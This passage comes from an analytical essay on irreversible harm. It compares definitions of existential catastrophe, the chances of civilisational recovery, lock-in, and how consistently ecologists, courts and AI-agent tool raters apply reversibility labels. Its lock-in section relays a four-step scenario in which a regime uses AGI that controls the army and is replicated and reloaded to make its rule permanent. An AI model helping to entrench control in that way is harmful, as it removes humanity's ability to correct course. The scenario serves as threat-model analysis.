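| 1,000 years | 0 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 years | 1% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 years | 10% | 10.1% |
| 100,000 years | 0 | 10% |

On this view, a 100,000-year wait for recovery, many times longer than recorded history, does only as much damage as a 10 per cent chance of never recovering. Slowness alone therefore seldom makes a harm effectively irreversible, but a low chance of recovery does. Bostrom, who considers futures of billions of years, calls even a delay of several million years "brief".

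The result depends heavily on T. If humanity would last only another 10,000 years anyway, a 1,000-year collapse would take up a tenth of its future. In a comment on the online post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, a reader points out that even a constant risk of 0.01 per cent per century would make survival for 10 billion years practically impossible. At that risk, humanity could expect to last about a million years, and at 1 per cent per century only about 10,000. People who think the risk will stay high should therefore mind delay more than Bostrom does.

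The calculation also gives later years the same weight as earlier ones. With a discount rate of just 1 per cent a year, the first 1,000 years would contain more than 99.99 per cent of the value, so the slow but certain recovery would be almost as bad as extinction.

### Three definitions of existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. Writers disagree about how to classify events that leave some chance of recovery. Bostrom's definition covers premature extinction and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of the potential for a desirable future. One of his categories is a technologically advanced future that is "irremediably" flawed, meaning that nobody can "feasibly" put it right later. Applying this category requires deciding how much effort a correction can take before it is no longer feasible.

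Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, describes losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". A post for the research group Convergence Analysis quotes the book's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord includes a collapse "where there remains some remote chance of recovery". He doesn't specify how remote the chance must be, but a collapse counts only if very little of the potential remains.

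In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) tested Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe on a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. If the takeover is not an existential catastrophe, the term leaves out something that people have the same reasons to prevent. If it is one and humanity later escapes, the supposedly permanent loss was temporary. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability.

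The table applies the three definitions to a regime under which each year has zero value. In the cases with a chance of escape, escape happens either soon or never.

| Prospects | Bostrom | Ord | Cotton-Barratt and Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain escape after 1,000 years | No | No | No: 0.1% lost |
| 90% chance of escape | Unclear | No | Probably not: 10% lost |
| 50% chance of escape | Unclear | Probably not | Borderline: 50% lost |
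| 1% chance of escape | Unclear | Yes | Yes: 99% lost |

The expected-value definition does not require anyone to decide whether the regime is reversible, because each percentage-point reduction in the chance of escape reduces expected value by the same amount, including the reduction that makes escape impossible. The definition still needs a threshold for how big a loss counts as a "large fraction". The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that 90 per cent would do and that 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

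The definition has some odd results. Suppose the expected value of the future was 100 before the takeover and is 1 afterwards, because the chance of escape is 1 per cent. If the regime later removes that chance, Cotton-Barratt and Ord count a second existential catastrophe, because most of the remaining expected value has been lost, even though the takeover reduced expected value by 99 and the second event reduced it by 1. If humanity does escape, they still count the takeover as an existential catastrophe and call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value.

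### What "potential" could mean

Greaves examines whether a definition based on potential could avoid probabilities. One proposal equates humanity's potential with the best future that is still possible. But if a dictatorship has a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown, the best future is still possible, so under this proposal the dictatorship destroys no potential. Even extinction might destroy none, because an extremely unlikely quantum fluctuation could reassemble humanity atom by atom. The strict view of irreversibility has the same problem when it counts any reversal that is possible in principle, however improbable.

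Another proposal defines potential as how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could from now on. Greaves rejects this too. Many of the scenarios that worry people are bad because humanity is not expected to act well. For example, a dictatorship that its rulers could dissolve tomorrow would hardly reduce potential in this sense, even if they were unlikely to do so. Possibilists faced a similar objection about the factory owner who could clean up a spill but won't. Greaves concludes that the most plausible reading of "potential" makes it equivalent to expected value.

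Another choice is whether to judge an event by its actual outcome or by what people could expect. Judged by outcome, a takeover that ends after ten years was never an existential catastrophe, even if it had a 99 per cent chance of lasting forever. Greaves thinks this is a reasonable way to use the term, although it means nobody could be sure at the time whether an existential catastrophe had happened. Spending a great deal to prevent the takeover would still make sense, because of the high risk that it would last forever.

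One problem with judging by expectation is that it can treat bad news as a loss. In one of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent while its subjects still hope to overthrow it. When they discover the truth, their estimate of the future's value falls sharply, but the discovery hasn't made anything worse. Greaves would therefore count only the losses that an event causes, not bad news about losses that have already happened. Similarly, a survey that finds mercury in a lake lowers everyone's estimate of the lake's future, but the survey didn't cause the pollution.

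### The people who live through the delay

A 1,000-year collapse is a loss of only 0.1 per cent because the imagined future is so long. If 500 million people are alive at any time during the collapse and live for 50 years on average, about 10 million are born each year. That makes about 10 billion people born during the collapse, more than are alive today. The length of the future does not reduce the harm to any of them, and by Pols and Romijn's test the collapse is irreversible for all of them except those alive near the end.

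Some moral theories give the collapse much more weight than the calculation does. The calculation assumes that a good life in the distant future counts as much as one today, and that it is a loss if such lives never exist. Greaves notes that it is less clear how bad extinction would be on "person-affecting" views, which hold roughly that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who hold such views may care less about Parfit's second war and more about what happens to survivors of the first.

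The calculation gives the bad years zero value, but their value could be negative. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people to torture, after which life returns to normal. With enough victims, this brief episode would reduce expected value as much as extinction would. Greaves considers the case unrealistic and suggests that a definition could require permanence to keep attention on more likely dangers. For a 1,000-year regime to reduce the value of a million-year future by even 10 per cent, each of its years would have to be as bad as 99 ordinary years are good.

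### When delay makes recovery less likely

Even for someone who cares only about the long-term total, the strongest reason to worry about delay is that something else may go wrong in the meantime. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a regime that rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano prevents farming for decades and kills everyone. They place the catastrophe at the takeover rather than the eruption, because once nobody could escape the regime, something was bound to end humanity eventually.

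A collapsed civilisation could face the same kind of risk. Suppose its weakness adds a 0.01 per cent chance of extinction each year. Over 1,000 years, the chance that people die out before recovering is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. The expected loss rises from 0.1 per cent to 9.6 per cent, nearly all of it from the risk that civilisation never recovers. Halving the recovery time would roughly halve the loss, so faster recovery can be very valuable even when the lost years matter little.

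It is hard to estimate how large this extra risk would be. Bostrom argues that natural events such as asteroid impacts are very unlikely to wipe out humanity in any given century, and that most of the danger comes from new technology. Survivors who had lost the ability to engineer viruses would be safe from that threat. But they would be fewer and poorer than we are, so a natural disaster that we could survive might kill them all. They would also have to go through the dangerous stages of technological development again as they recovered.

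### Would civilisation recover from a collapse?

Bostrom expects that people would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, for example after a nuclear war. Anyone who claims that a collapse would be permanent therefore has to explain why recovery would fail. An endless cycle of collapse and recovery is even harder to explain, because its cause would have to destroy civilisation every time without ever killing everyone, and keep recurring even though each new civilisation could learn from the last. The more cycles someone predicts, the less likely the pattern is to hold.

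History gives some support to this optimism. *Existential risk and future of humanity* (2020) recounts how bubonic plague killed between 25 and 50 per cent of the people in affected regions, where civilisation faltered but recovered. The 1918 influenza killed between 3 and 6 per cent of the world's population without causing a collapse. However, these cases offer much less evidence about a world in which almost everyone has died and no functioning region remains to trade with or learn from.

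Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat the catastrophe and the failure to recover as separate claims, each needing its own evidence. Their October 2026 analysis concerns disasters in which artificial intelligence plays a part, but the distinction applies to any cause. They consider three permanent outcomes: extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and "disempowerment", in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose all real influence over the future. If p_cat is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe and Q_cat is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes once it has happened, the risk of reaching a permanent outcome by way of a catastrophe is

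p_cat × (1 − Q_cat).

Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates. As an invented example, if p_cat is 4 per cent and Q_cat is 90 per cent, the risk is 0.4 per cent. Halving the chance of a catastrophe would reduce it to 0.2 per cent, and so would raising Q_cat to 95 per cent, perhaps by storing seeds and technical manuals where survivors could find them. The formula leaves out permanent outcomes that happen without a catastrophe. For example, people might hand decisions over to automated systems one after another until they could no longer take any back. Sienicki and Sienicki add the probability of such cases separately.

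Some writers on the long-term future define recovery as regaining the capacity for a viable human future, which does not require rebuilding today's institutions. A successor civilisation with different technology and no nation states could therefore count as a full recovery. These writers also distinguish how long a collapse lasts from whether it is permanent, since a collapse that lasts for centuries may still be recoverable.

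Sienicki and Sienicki warn that neither a low estimated chance of recovery nor a failure to recover by a particular date shows that a collapse is irreversible. Ord, by contrast, is willing to call a collapse an existential catastrophe while a remote chance of recovery remains. Both sides could accept the same probabilities, because they disagree mostly about whether "existential catastrophe" should describe what eventually happens or what people can expect.

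A long failure to recover from a collapse is evidence that recovery is impossible. Suppose survivors initially think that recovery either is impossible or has a 0.2 per cent chance of happening each year, and that these two possibilities are equally likely. After a century without recovery, they should put the probability that it is impossible at 55 per cent, rising to 73 per cent after 500 years and 88 per cent after 1,000. The probability never reaches 100 per cent, and no date marks the point at which the collapse became permanent. Survivors could learn more by finding out what was preventing recovery. If it was a lack of accessible fuel, for instance, they could look for other sources of energy.

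Even if humanity went extinct, another civilisation might take its place. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, estimates a chance of more than 50 per cent that another species would rebuild civilisation if most other mammals survived, since it would have hundreds of millions of years to evolve. The essay also gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe. If these replacements would be as good as our civilisation, preventing human extinction might be worth only a quarter of what it seems. Bostrom is more doubtful, because the catastrophe might also kill the great apes and our other close relatives, and an intelligent successor might lack the qualities that make our own future worth having. Whether extinction is reversible in this sense therefore depends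 partly on whether another species' civilisation would be an acceptable substitute for ours.

### How long lock-in could last

A bad state of society can be permanent even if somebody could end it at any time, just as damage to a lake can be permanent if a government could dredge it but never will. Forethought points out that rulers who shape society to their liking could change their minds, but may never do so. Such cases are among the main examples of lock-in, in which institutions or values become very hard to change.

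*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also from Forethought, defines lock-in as entering, or being drawn towards, a state that civilisation is "extremely unlikely to ever leave". The earlier essay prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world is locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. It notes that no clear line separates lock-in from other lasting effects.

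No human institution has come close to lasting a million years. If a regime has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year, it will last 1,000 years on average, which is a small part of the future covered by the earlier calculation. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its chance of ending each year would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could make that kind of stability technically possible. They think that institutions built on it could pursue almost any fixed set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Forethought explains how a dominant world power might do it:

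1. It trains an AI to understand a constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AI control over the police and the army, which would themselves consist of loyal machines.
3. It stores copies of the AI in many places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time, to check that later versions have kept the same goal.

Past regimes had no equivalent of the last step. Their founders died, and successors reinterpreted or abandoned what they had set up. Forethought adds that rulers might live indefinitely, or design the next generation to share their values, and would then have little need to suppress dissent. If so, past upheaval is a poor guide to whether a future regime would last, just as a roulette ball's wild movements don't stop it from settling in a slot.

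This argument is about what would be feasible, and every step could fail. The AI would need to have the goal the rulers intended, and no rival could be strong enough to interfere. A blog post, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects to the word "forever", because even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That objection is fair, but a regime that lasted a billion years would still last a thousand times as long as a million-year future.

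A more basic objection is that the effects of anything short of extinction eventually fade, as those of empires and religions have. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a regime's chance of ending need not stay constant. A dictator secure for only ten years could use them to gain another twenty, and develop AGI in that time. A forecast based on the regime's early weakness would then badly underestimate how long it would last. The essay judges lock-in this century to be at least as likely as extinction. Nobody has observed a lock-in of this kind, so that estimate is much less certain than the claim that one is possible.

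### Permanent losses that fall short of catastrophe

If lock-in is possible, a small permanent loss can matter more than a long delay. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a hypothetical example in which governments decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would also make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. If the future is worth 100 without the government and without extinction, its expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 if they refuse and 95 if they agree. Agreeing gains 1 by removing the extinction risk but loses 5 because civilisation is permanently less valuable.

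Neither outcome of agreeing to the world government is an existential catastrophe, so someone who simply minimised existential risk would agree to it. That rule works well if nearly all possible futures are either very good or almost worthless, but *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that they probably aren't. In a million-year future, the permanent 5 per cent decline loses as much value as 50,000 years of total collapse.

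The essay recommends postponing some decisions that could become permanent, such as how to divide up the resources of space. It also recommends that major treaties lapse unless governments renew them. Bostrom supports such caution by appealing to option value. He argues that we may be badly confused about what makes a future good, so keeping the ability to find out and change course is very valuable. But a renewal clause protects that ability only if those who might refuse to renew the treaty still have the power to refuse when it comes up for renewal.

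## Whether people apply the label consistently

A rule about irreversible harm is fair only if different officials would give the same harm the same label. The broadest evidence on how people use the word comes from a review by Buhr and colleagues, who read 996 articles in full and found 91 that made substantial use of "irreversible" or "reversible". Of those 91, 74.7 per cent defined neither term, and 18.7 per cent gave no timescale or an unclear one. Another 319 articles used the words only in passing, 38.1 per cent of them in a warning.

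These figures measure missing definitions, not disagreement. Glaciologists may mean the same thing by the word without defining it, or define it carefully and still disagree about a particular glacier. Measuring disagreement requires asking at least two people about the same case. The review also left out books, synonyms such as "irretrievable", and research that treats societies and ecosystems as one system, so writers may be more or less careful in work it didn't cover.

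### When two people rate the same harm

The closest thing to a direct test concerns frogs, toads and salamanders that people have moved outside their native range. A scheme called EICAT sorts the damage such species do into five levels. The two highest, "major" and "massive", both involve changes to a whole community of native species, and they differ mainly in whether those changes are reversible. In *How repeatable is the Environmental Impact Classification of Alien Taxa (EICAT)?*, Kumschick, Measey and colleagues (2017) compared two independent assessments that had used the scheme, one by a single specialist and one by a team.

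For four of the 13 species covered by both assessments, one assessment called the damage irreversible and the other reversible, largely from the same research. Four out of 13 probably understates the disagreement about reversibility, because the question arises only for species that both assessments put in the top two levels, and some of the 13 were lower.

The scheme's guidelines count damage as irreversible "in practice" if undoing it would take so much effort or money that nobody would do it. Kumschick and colleagues say that this part is more open to interpretation than the rest. The comparison suggests that careful scientists can read the same studies and disagree about where this wide definition of irreversibility applies. But the specialist had finished before the guidelines came out, and shared instructions might have removed some of the disagreement. Most of the other differences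 between the two assessments arose because they used different references. The assessments differed on 35 of 43 combinations of a species and a way of doing damage, and in 25 of those cases they had used different references.

The comparison's authors, who include the people who made both assessments, conclude that the scheme itself was not at fault. In *Improving the Environmental Impact Classification for Alien Taxa (EICAT)*, Volery, Blackburn and colleagues later summarised revisions to the scheme, including a change to the line between the two highest levels.

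Larger studies of invasive species have tested whole impact scores instead of reversibility. In *Consistency of impact assessment protocols for non-native species* (2019), 89 specialists used 11 scoring systems to make 2,614 assessments of 57 species. The spread of scores across assessors (the standard deviation) averaged 40 per cent of the mean score and reached 223 per cent in the worst case. Bernardo Madrid, González Moreno and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Consistency in impact assessments of invasive species is generally high* (2022), though they also found that consistency depends on the scoring system and the type of impact. Neither result applies directly to reversibility, which is only one component of such scores.

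The same raters can give different ratings when they change methods. Ijäs, Kuitunen and Jalava (2009), in *Developing the RIAM method (rapid impact assessment matrix)*, judged the environmental and social effects of 36 projects in Finland, first by intuition and then with a scoring system that includes reversibility. The scoring system gave notably different and generally milder ratings. The three raters discussed each project until they agreed, so the study doesn't show how much their ratings would have differed if they had scored separately.

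### One lake on four scales

Some of the inconsistency comes from differences between the scales used to rate impacts. On the scale that Ijäs and colleagues used, an impact is irreversible if restoration will take at least 10 to 15 years. A scale on the website of the South African heritage agency SAHRA is based on how much of an impact people can reverse, without regard to time. A scale from the Egyptian gas company EGAS (2019) has separate scores for how long an effect lasts and whether anyone can restore the original conditions, "by rebuilding or natural means".

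Suppose that dredging would remove 95 per cent of a lake's mercury but take 20 years, while fresh sediment would bury the mercury in 80 years if nobody did anything. The scales give these results:

| Scale | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ijäs and colleagues | How long will restoration take? | Irreversible |
| SAHRA | What share can people reverse? | Completely reversible |
| EGAS, score for persistence | How long will the effect last? | Permanent, because it exceeds five years |
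| IPCC's current definition, over a century | Will nature take substantially longer than the period of interest? | Not irreversible |

Four assessors could agree on every fact about the lake and still file reports that appear to contradict each other. A reader who saw only the labels could not tell that the assessors had answered different questions.

A scale can also build in a disputed assumption. *A practical tool for assessing ecosystem services enhancement and degradation* lets experts call an invasive species' effect irreversible only if it is "intense", on the assumption that ecosystems recover naturally from anything milder. That is often true, but in Kahn and O'Neill's model lake a single harvest of 20 fish permanently changed the mix of species. An expert who thinks a mild effect will be permanent can't record that on this scale.

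### Undoing what an AI agent has done

Software developers now face a small-scale version of the same problem, because operators of AI agents have to decide which actions, such as editing files, sending messages or changing databases, need a person's approval. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposed five classes of reversibility for such actions. Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 software tools that agents can use. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, chosen so that every class was well represented.

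| Class | Meaning | Draft labels | Reviewer's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect on anything outside | 34 | 29 |
| R1 | Exactly restorable | 31 | 2 |
| R2 | An accepted equivalent is available at a known, limited cost | 18 | 26 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 33 | 26 |
| R4 | Irreversible | 34 | 65 |

Sufi left two tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of the other 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were more pessimistic and six were more optimistic. Sufi rated nearly twice as many actions irreversible as the draft did, and almost none exactly restorable.

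Waghmare and Sufi stress that this was not an independent test. The reviewer was one of the two authors and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. The reasons for the differences are more informative than the match rate. The draft labels and the reviewer's ratings were based on different assumptions about whether outsiders might already have seen a change, who could reverse it, and whether to allow for possible failures.

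*DelegationBench* (2026) had three people judge separately when an AI agent should act and when it should check first. It didn't ask about reversibility, but an approval rule based on reversibility has to settle the same question. Each person chose one of four responses for each of 156 scenarios. Their agreement was 0.44 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.54 when the only question was whether the agent should simply go ahead. One person gave the top confidence rating to all but one scenario, so high confidence didn't guarantee that the others would agree.

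Scales for the wider harms of AI are less exact. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) ranks 11 categories of harm from most to least irreversible. Environmental harm is first, personal financial harm is last, and damage to physical infrastructure ranks above bodily harm. The paper describes infrastructure damage as partly reversible "but often expensive and time-consuming", without specifying how much expense would be too much. The EU's code of practice for AI doesn't define "extraordinary" effort either. A ranking of whole categories is also little help in judging particular cases. A collapsed footbridge is easier to reverse than a death, and a family that loses its only house to fraud may never recover.

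### "Irreparable harm" in American courts

American judges have applied a similar label for much longer. A company challenging a regulation can ask a court to suspend it in the meantime, but the company normally has to show, among other things, that it will otherwise suffer irreparable harm. A loss that the other side can later repay doesn't normally qualify, however large it is. But companies can't recover damages from the federal government for money they spend obeying an unlawful regulation, and judges disagree about whether that makes the expense an irreparable harm.

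An article on the legal website Mondaq describes two ways courts decide whether a financial loss is irreparable. Courts in Washington, D.C., tend to ask how badly the loss would hurt the business, and often require something close to ruin. In 2024, a federal court in Massachusetts heard a challenge by lobster fishers to a government closure of fishing grounds. It asked whether the fishers could recover their losses, and found the harm irreparable because they couldn't. If a giant company spent $50 million that it couldn't recover and was barely affected, the harm would probably be reparable under the first approach and irreparable under the second.

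The fishers' lawyers wrote the article, and they argue that even a loss of one cent should count. The Massachusetts court quoted a test that refers to "substantial injury", so the ruling may not go that far.

Large recoverable losses cause a different difficulty. Suppose a small manufacturer is sure to win $5 million in damages from a competitor in three years but will go bankrupt in one. It can recover the money, but too late to save the business. Or the competitor may go bankrupt and be unable to pay. Sidak, in *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?*, accepts that harm can be irreparable because a defendant can't afford damages, but thinks bankruptcy law and company takeovers are better ways to deal with that. Sidak also doubts the common argument that business losses are irreparable because nobody can measure them, since economists can usually estimate them well enough.

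Appeals courts are split over whether routine compliance costs count as irreparable harm. According to Libertarian Guide's *Three Thoughts on the Stay Denial in West Virginia v. EPA*, the traditional view is that they don't, but over about a decade the Fifth and Sixth Circuits have come to treat them as if they do. The article objects that this is making the irreparable harm requirement meaningless, because nearly every regulation imposes some cost on someone. SunCoke, a company asking the Environmental Protection Agency to postpone a rule, quoted a judicial opinion that obeying an invalid regulation "almost always" causes irreparable harm. If that is right, the label does little to separate urgent cases from ordinary ones.

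Whether spending counts as irreparable harm can also depend on when it has to begin. When the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) refused to suspend a rule on power plants, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the challengers would probably win on at least some points. But he thought they were unlikely to suffer irreparable harm before a lower court decided the case, because they didn't have to start compliance work until June 2025. The same spending could have counted as irreparable if the deadline had been earlier.

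It is harder to tell how often courts disagree about the label itself. Bloomberg Law's *D.C. Circuit's Opaque Approach on EPA Rules Perplexes Litigants* reports that seven appeals courts suspended the EPA's rejections of individual states' pollution plans, while the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the federal plan that replaced them. The Supreme Court then suspended the federal plan. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a different order from the other appeals courts, and irreparable injury is only one of several questions that judges must consider under the Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024). The D.C. Circuit gave only brief reasons, as it usually does, so its refusal may have had nothing to do with irreparability.

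### Why the labels differ

People often disagree about the label because they describe the act differently. Waghmare and Sufi found that "closing a browser tab" had different effects depending on the browser and the page. When they restored a closed tab in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, unsaved text in a simple form came back. In their test of Safari it didn't, and text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. Similarly, a logging company may say that it is removing trees, which can grow again, while its opponents say that it is destroying an old forest.

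People can disagree about the baseline even when the earlier state is perfectly known. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the original. The restored file matched the original exactly, but the second writer's work was gone. Someone who only wants the original back would call the agent's edit reversible, while someone who wants the file as it would have been without the agent would say that this method of reversal had failed. The same disagreement could arise over a lake that people have used for forty years since it was polluted, because returning it to its earlier state could destroy things they have since come to value.

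The label also depends on whose costs and powers count. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, an action is exactly restorable only if whoever took it could reverse it without anyone else's help. The same deletion could therefore be restorable for a system administrator and hard to recover for a junior employee who has to ask the administrator. Both descriptions are correct, but readers can't tell from "restorable" alone which person it applies to.

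The choice of time horizon can change the label even when the facts don't change, as the four scales show for the lake. People with an interest in the result can therefore favor the horizon that suits them. SunCoke wanted more time, and the fishers' lawyers wanted a test that their clients could pass. They needn't have been dishonest, because the word is vague enough to allow several defensible answers, and people naturally find the convenient one more persuasive. The specialists who rated frogs disagreed even with no obvious financial stake in the answer, so disagreement is probably worse where money depends on it.

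### The jump at a threshold

Disagreement matters most when a lot depends on the label. In the earlier example of a harm that destroys something worth 100, people lose 99 if repair is barely worth its cost and 100 if it is not worth buying. Suppose a rule forbids irreversible harm and allows any other project whose benefits exceed its harm. Two projects would each bring benefits of 150. The one that causes a loss of 99 goes ahead and leaves people 51 better off. The rule forbids the one that causes a loss of 100, so people give up a gain of 50 even though its harm is only 1 greater.

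Real scales have similar jumps. On SAHRA's scale, an impact is "partly reversible" if people can reverse 89 per cent of it and "completely reversible" if they can reverse 90 per cent, even though a tenth of the damage would remain.

The label can matter even more when it determines which safeguards count. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study AI agents that act on behalf of banks and other firms. They assume that a reviewer can't catch an irreversible action in time, so in their model detecting and reversing a problem can't make an irreversible harm acceptable, and only prevention works. That conclusion is reasonable for an action that is complete in a millisecond, but applying it to a harm that is merely expensive to undo would mean ignoring safeguards that might work quite well.

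Small measurement errors are enough to produce inconsistent labels near a threshold. Suppose a harm counts as irreversible if reversing it would cost more than 80. Assessors' estimates are correct on average but normally distributed around the true cost, with a standard deviation of 8.

| True reversal cost | Chance that an assessor says "irreversible" | Chance that two assessors disagree |
|---|---|---|
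| 56 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 72 | 16% | 27% |
| 76 | 31% | 43% |
| 80 | 50% | 50% |

The assessors are equally skilled in every row. They would agree almost perfectly if a study included only extinctions and broken windows, but they would seem very unreliable if it included only borderline cases. We therefore can't derive a general error rate for the word "irreversible" from the four disagreements about 13 species.

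### Ways to reduce the inconsistency

The easiest remedy is to put the missing information next to the label. Buhr and colleagues recommend that scientists define the term, state the periods and places they have in mind, and say whose interests they have considered. An assessor of the lake might write: "We compare the lake with its condition before the factory opened. Dredging would remove 95 per cent of the mercury within 20 years. It would cost the town $15 million, and at present budgets there is about a 10 per cent chance that the town will pay." Another assessor may dispute the 10 per cent, but will know that the disagreement is about the town's budget.

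This kind of detail also makes a claim testable. Waghmare and Sufi want each record to specify what an action affects, who has the authority to restore it, what information they have saved, and how the recovery works. They tested one such claim, about undoing a saved change in the version-control program Git. The recovery worked in ordinary cases but lost some information if the user was in the middle of merging two versions. They could find this exception because the record named the exact recovery procedure.

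Training and discussion should also help. *Consistency of impact assessment protocols for non-native species* recommends expert assessors, clear guidelines and decisions by consensus. But a panel that reports only its agreed answer hides how much its members disagreed at first. Officials could ask each member for a separate rating before the discussion and publish the range with the final decision. Clear terms alone won't make practice uniform. Specialists in organ donation have long had Bernat's distinction between permanent and irreversible loss, yet *Ethical Issues in Uncontrolled Donation After Circulatory Determination of Death* reports that the approach to declaring death still varies considerably between countries.

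Adding intermediate classes makes the difference between neighboring classes smaller but also reduces agreement somewhat. The invasive-species specialists were more consistent when a system had fewer levels, and the three people in *DelegationBench* agreed more when they had two options than when they had four. However, a disagreement between "slowly reversible" and "irreversible" matters less than one between "reversible" and "irreversible", so a finer scale can make decisions more consistent even if the labels match less often.

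How much a reversibility class matters depends on how people use it. Ijäs and colleagues give each impact up to 4 points for reversibility and up to 12 for three other features combined, then multiply the total by scores for importance and size. Moving an impact from "slowly reversible" to "irreversible" adds only one point before the multiplication. They found that their changes to this group of criteria, including extra levels, made no significant difference to the final ratings.

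That makes the results stable, perhaps too stable. A locally important change that was permanent, irreversible and highly cumulative, in a sensitive area, could score 1 × 2 × (4 + 4 + 4 + 3) = 30, which counts as a "slight" impact in their system. If the change were the loss of a plant that grew nowhere else, most people would want the "irreversible" label to add more to the score.

A weight that rises smoothly can give irreversibility real influence without a jump. Suppose a government wants the benefits of a project to exceed its harm by 50 per cent if the harm is irreversible, because it wants to keep options open. A sharp rule applies that margin only when repair is not worth its cost. A smooth rule raises the margin steadily, from nothing when repair is free to 50 per cent when its cost reaches 80. For a harm that destroys something worth 100, of which repair would restore 80, the rules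 demand these benefits:

| Reversal cost | Loss | Benefits needed under the sharp rule | Benefits needed under the smooth rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40 | 40 | 45 |
| 60 | 80 | 80 | 110 |
| 79 | 99 | 99 | 148 |
| 80 | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Repair impossible | 100 | 150 | 150 |

A project with benefits of 120 would pass the sharp rule if a contractor quoted 79 for the repair and fail if the quote were 80. Under the smooth rule it would fail either way. A small change in the quote could still decide a project with benefits of 149, since every yes-or-no rule has a borderline, but by the rule's own standard a mistake there would matter very little. Somebody still has to choose the 50 per cent margin, and if they have already included the value of keeping options open in the loss, they will be counting it twice.

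Review dates are for labels that were right when chosen but have since become outdated. Waghmare and Sufi warn that their records can become stale when software changes. Courts sometimes allow for a review without setting a date. In *Bonus 103*, Vladeck quotes Kavanaugh explaining that the Supreme Court was refusing to suspend the power-plant rule "for now", which left the companies free to argue later that the harm had become imminent.

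### In defence of a sharp line

All these remedies take time, which an official with hundreds of permits to consider may not have. A sharp line is easier to apply, and people can tell in advance which side of it their case falls on. An AI agent about to delete a file has to decide at once whether to go ahead, hold off or ask.

A sharp line can also give companies less reason to dispute an estimate. In the example, a company that gets the estimated cost of repair reduced from 60 to 40 lowers the benefits it has to show by 35 under the smooth rule but by only 20 under the sharp one, so the smooth rule gives it more reason to hire a consultant who will produce a lower figure. The sharp rule gives it more reason when the estimate is close to the line, because a reduction from 81 to 79 lowers the benefits it has to show by 51 under the sharp rule and by only about 2 under the smooth one. Which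 rule produces less argument depends on how many cases are close to the line.

People who disagree with where a line is drawn may also work around it. A D.C. Circuit (2025) opinion acknowledges that the court has consistently postponed the effect of its rulings when cancelling a rule would be disruptive, without requiring anyone to show irreparable harm. This practice may be sensible, but it means the formal test no longer predicts what judges will do.

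Officials can draw the line cautiously so that most mistakes are overcautious. Waghmare and Sufi treat any action that their system doesn't recognise as irreversible, and require approval for anything rated R2 or higher. They applied these rules to records of 1,209 harmless runs by an AI agent. The system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, and only 119 of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without an interruption. People who face that many requests may start approving them without looking.

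A fixed threshold does the least damage when crossing it leads to a closer look instead of a ban. A planning office could use a crude test, such as whether recovery would take more than ten years, to decide which projects need a full estimate of cost, probability and residual loss. If a harmless project exceeds the threshold, the developer pays for an unnecessary study. But a dangerous project below the threshold gets no study at all, so the office should set the threshold low and examine a random sample of the projects below it.
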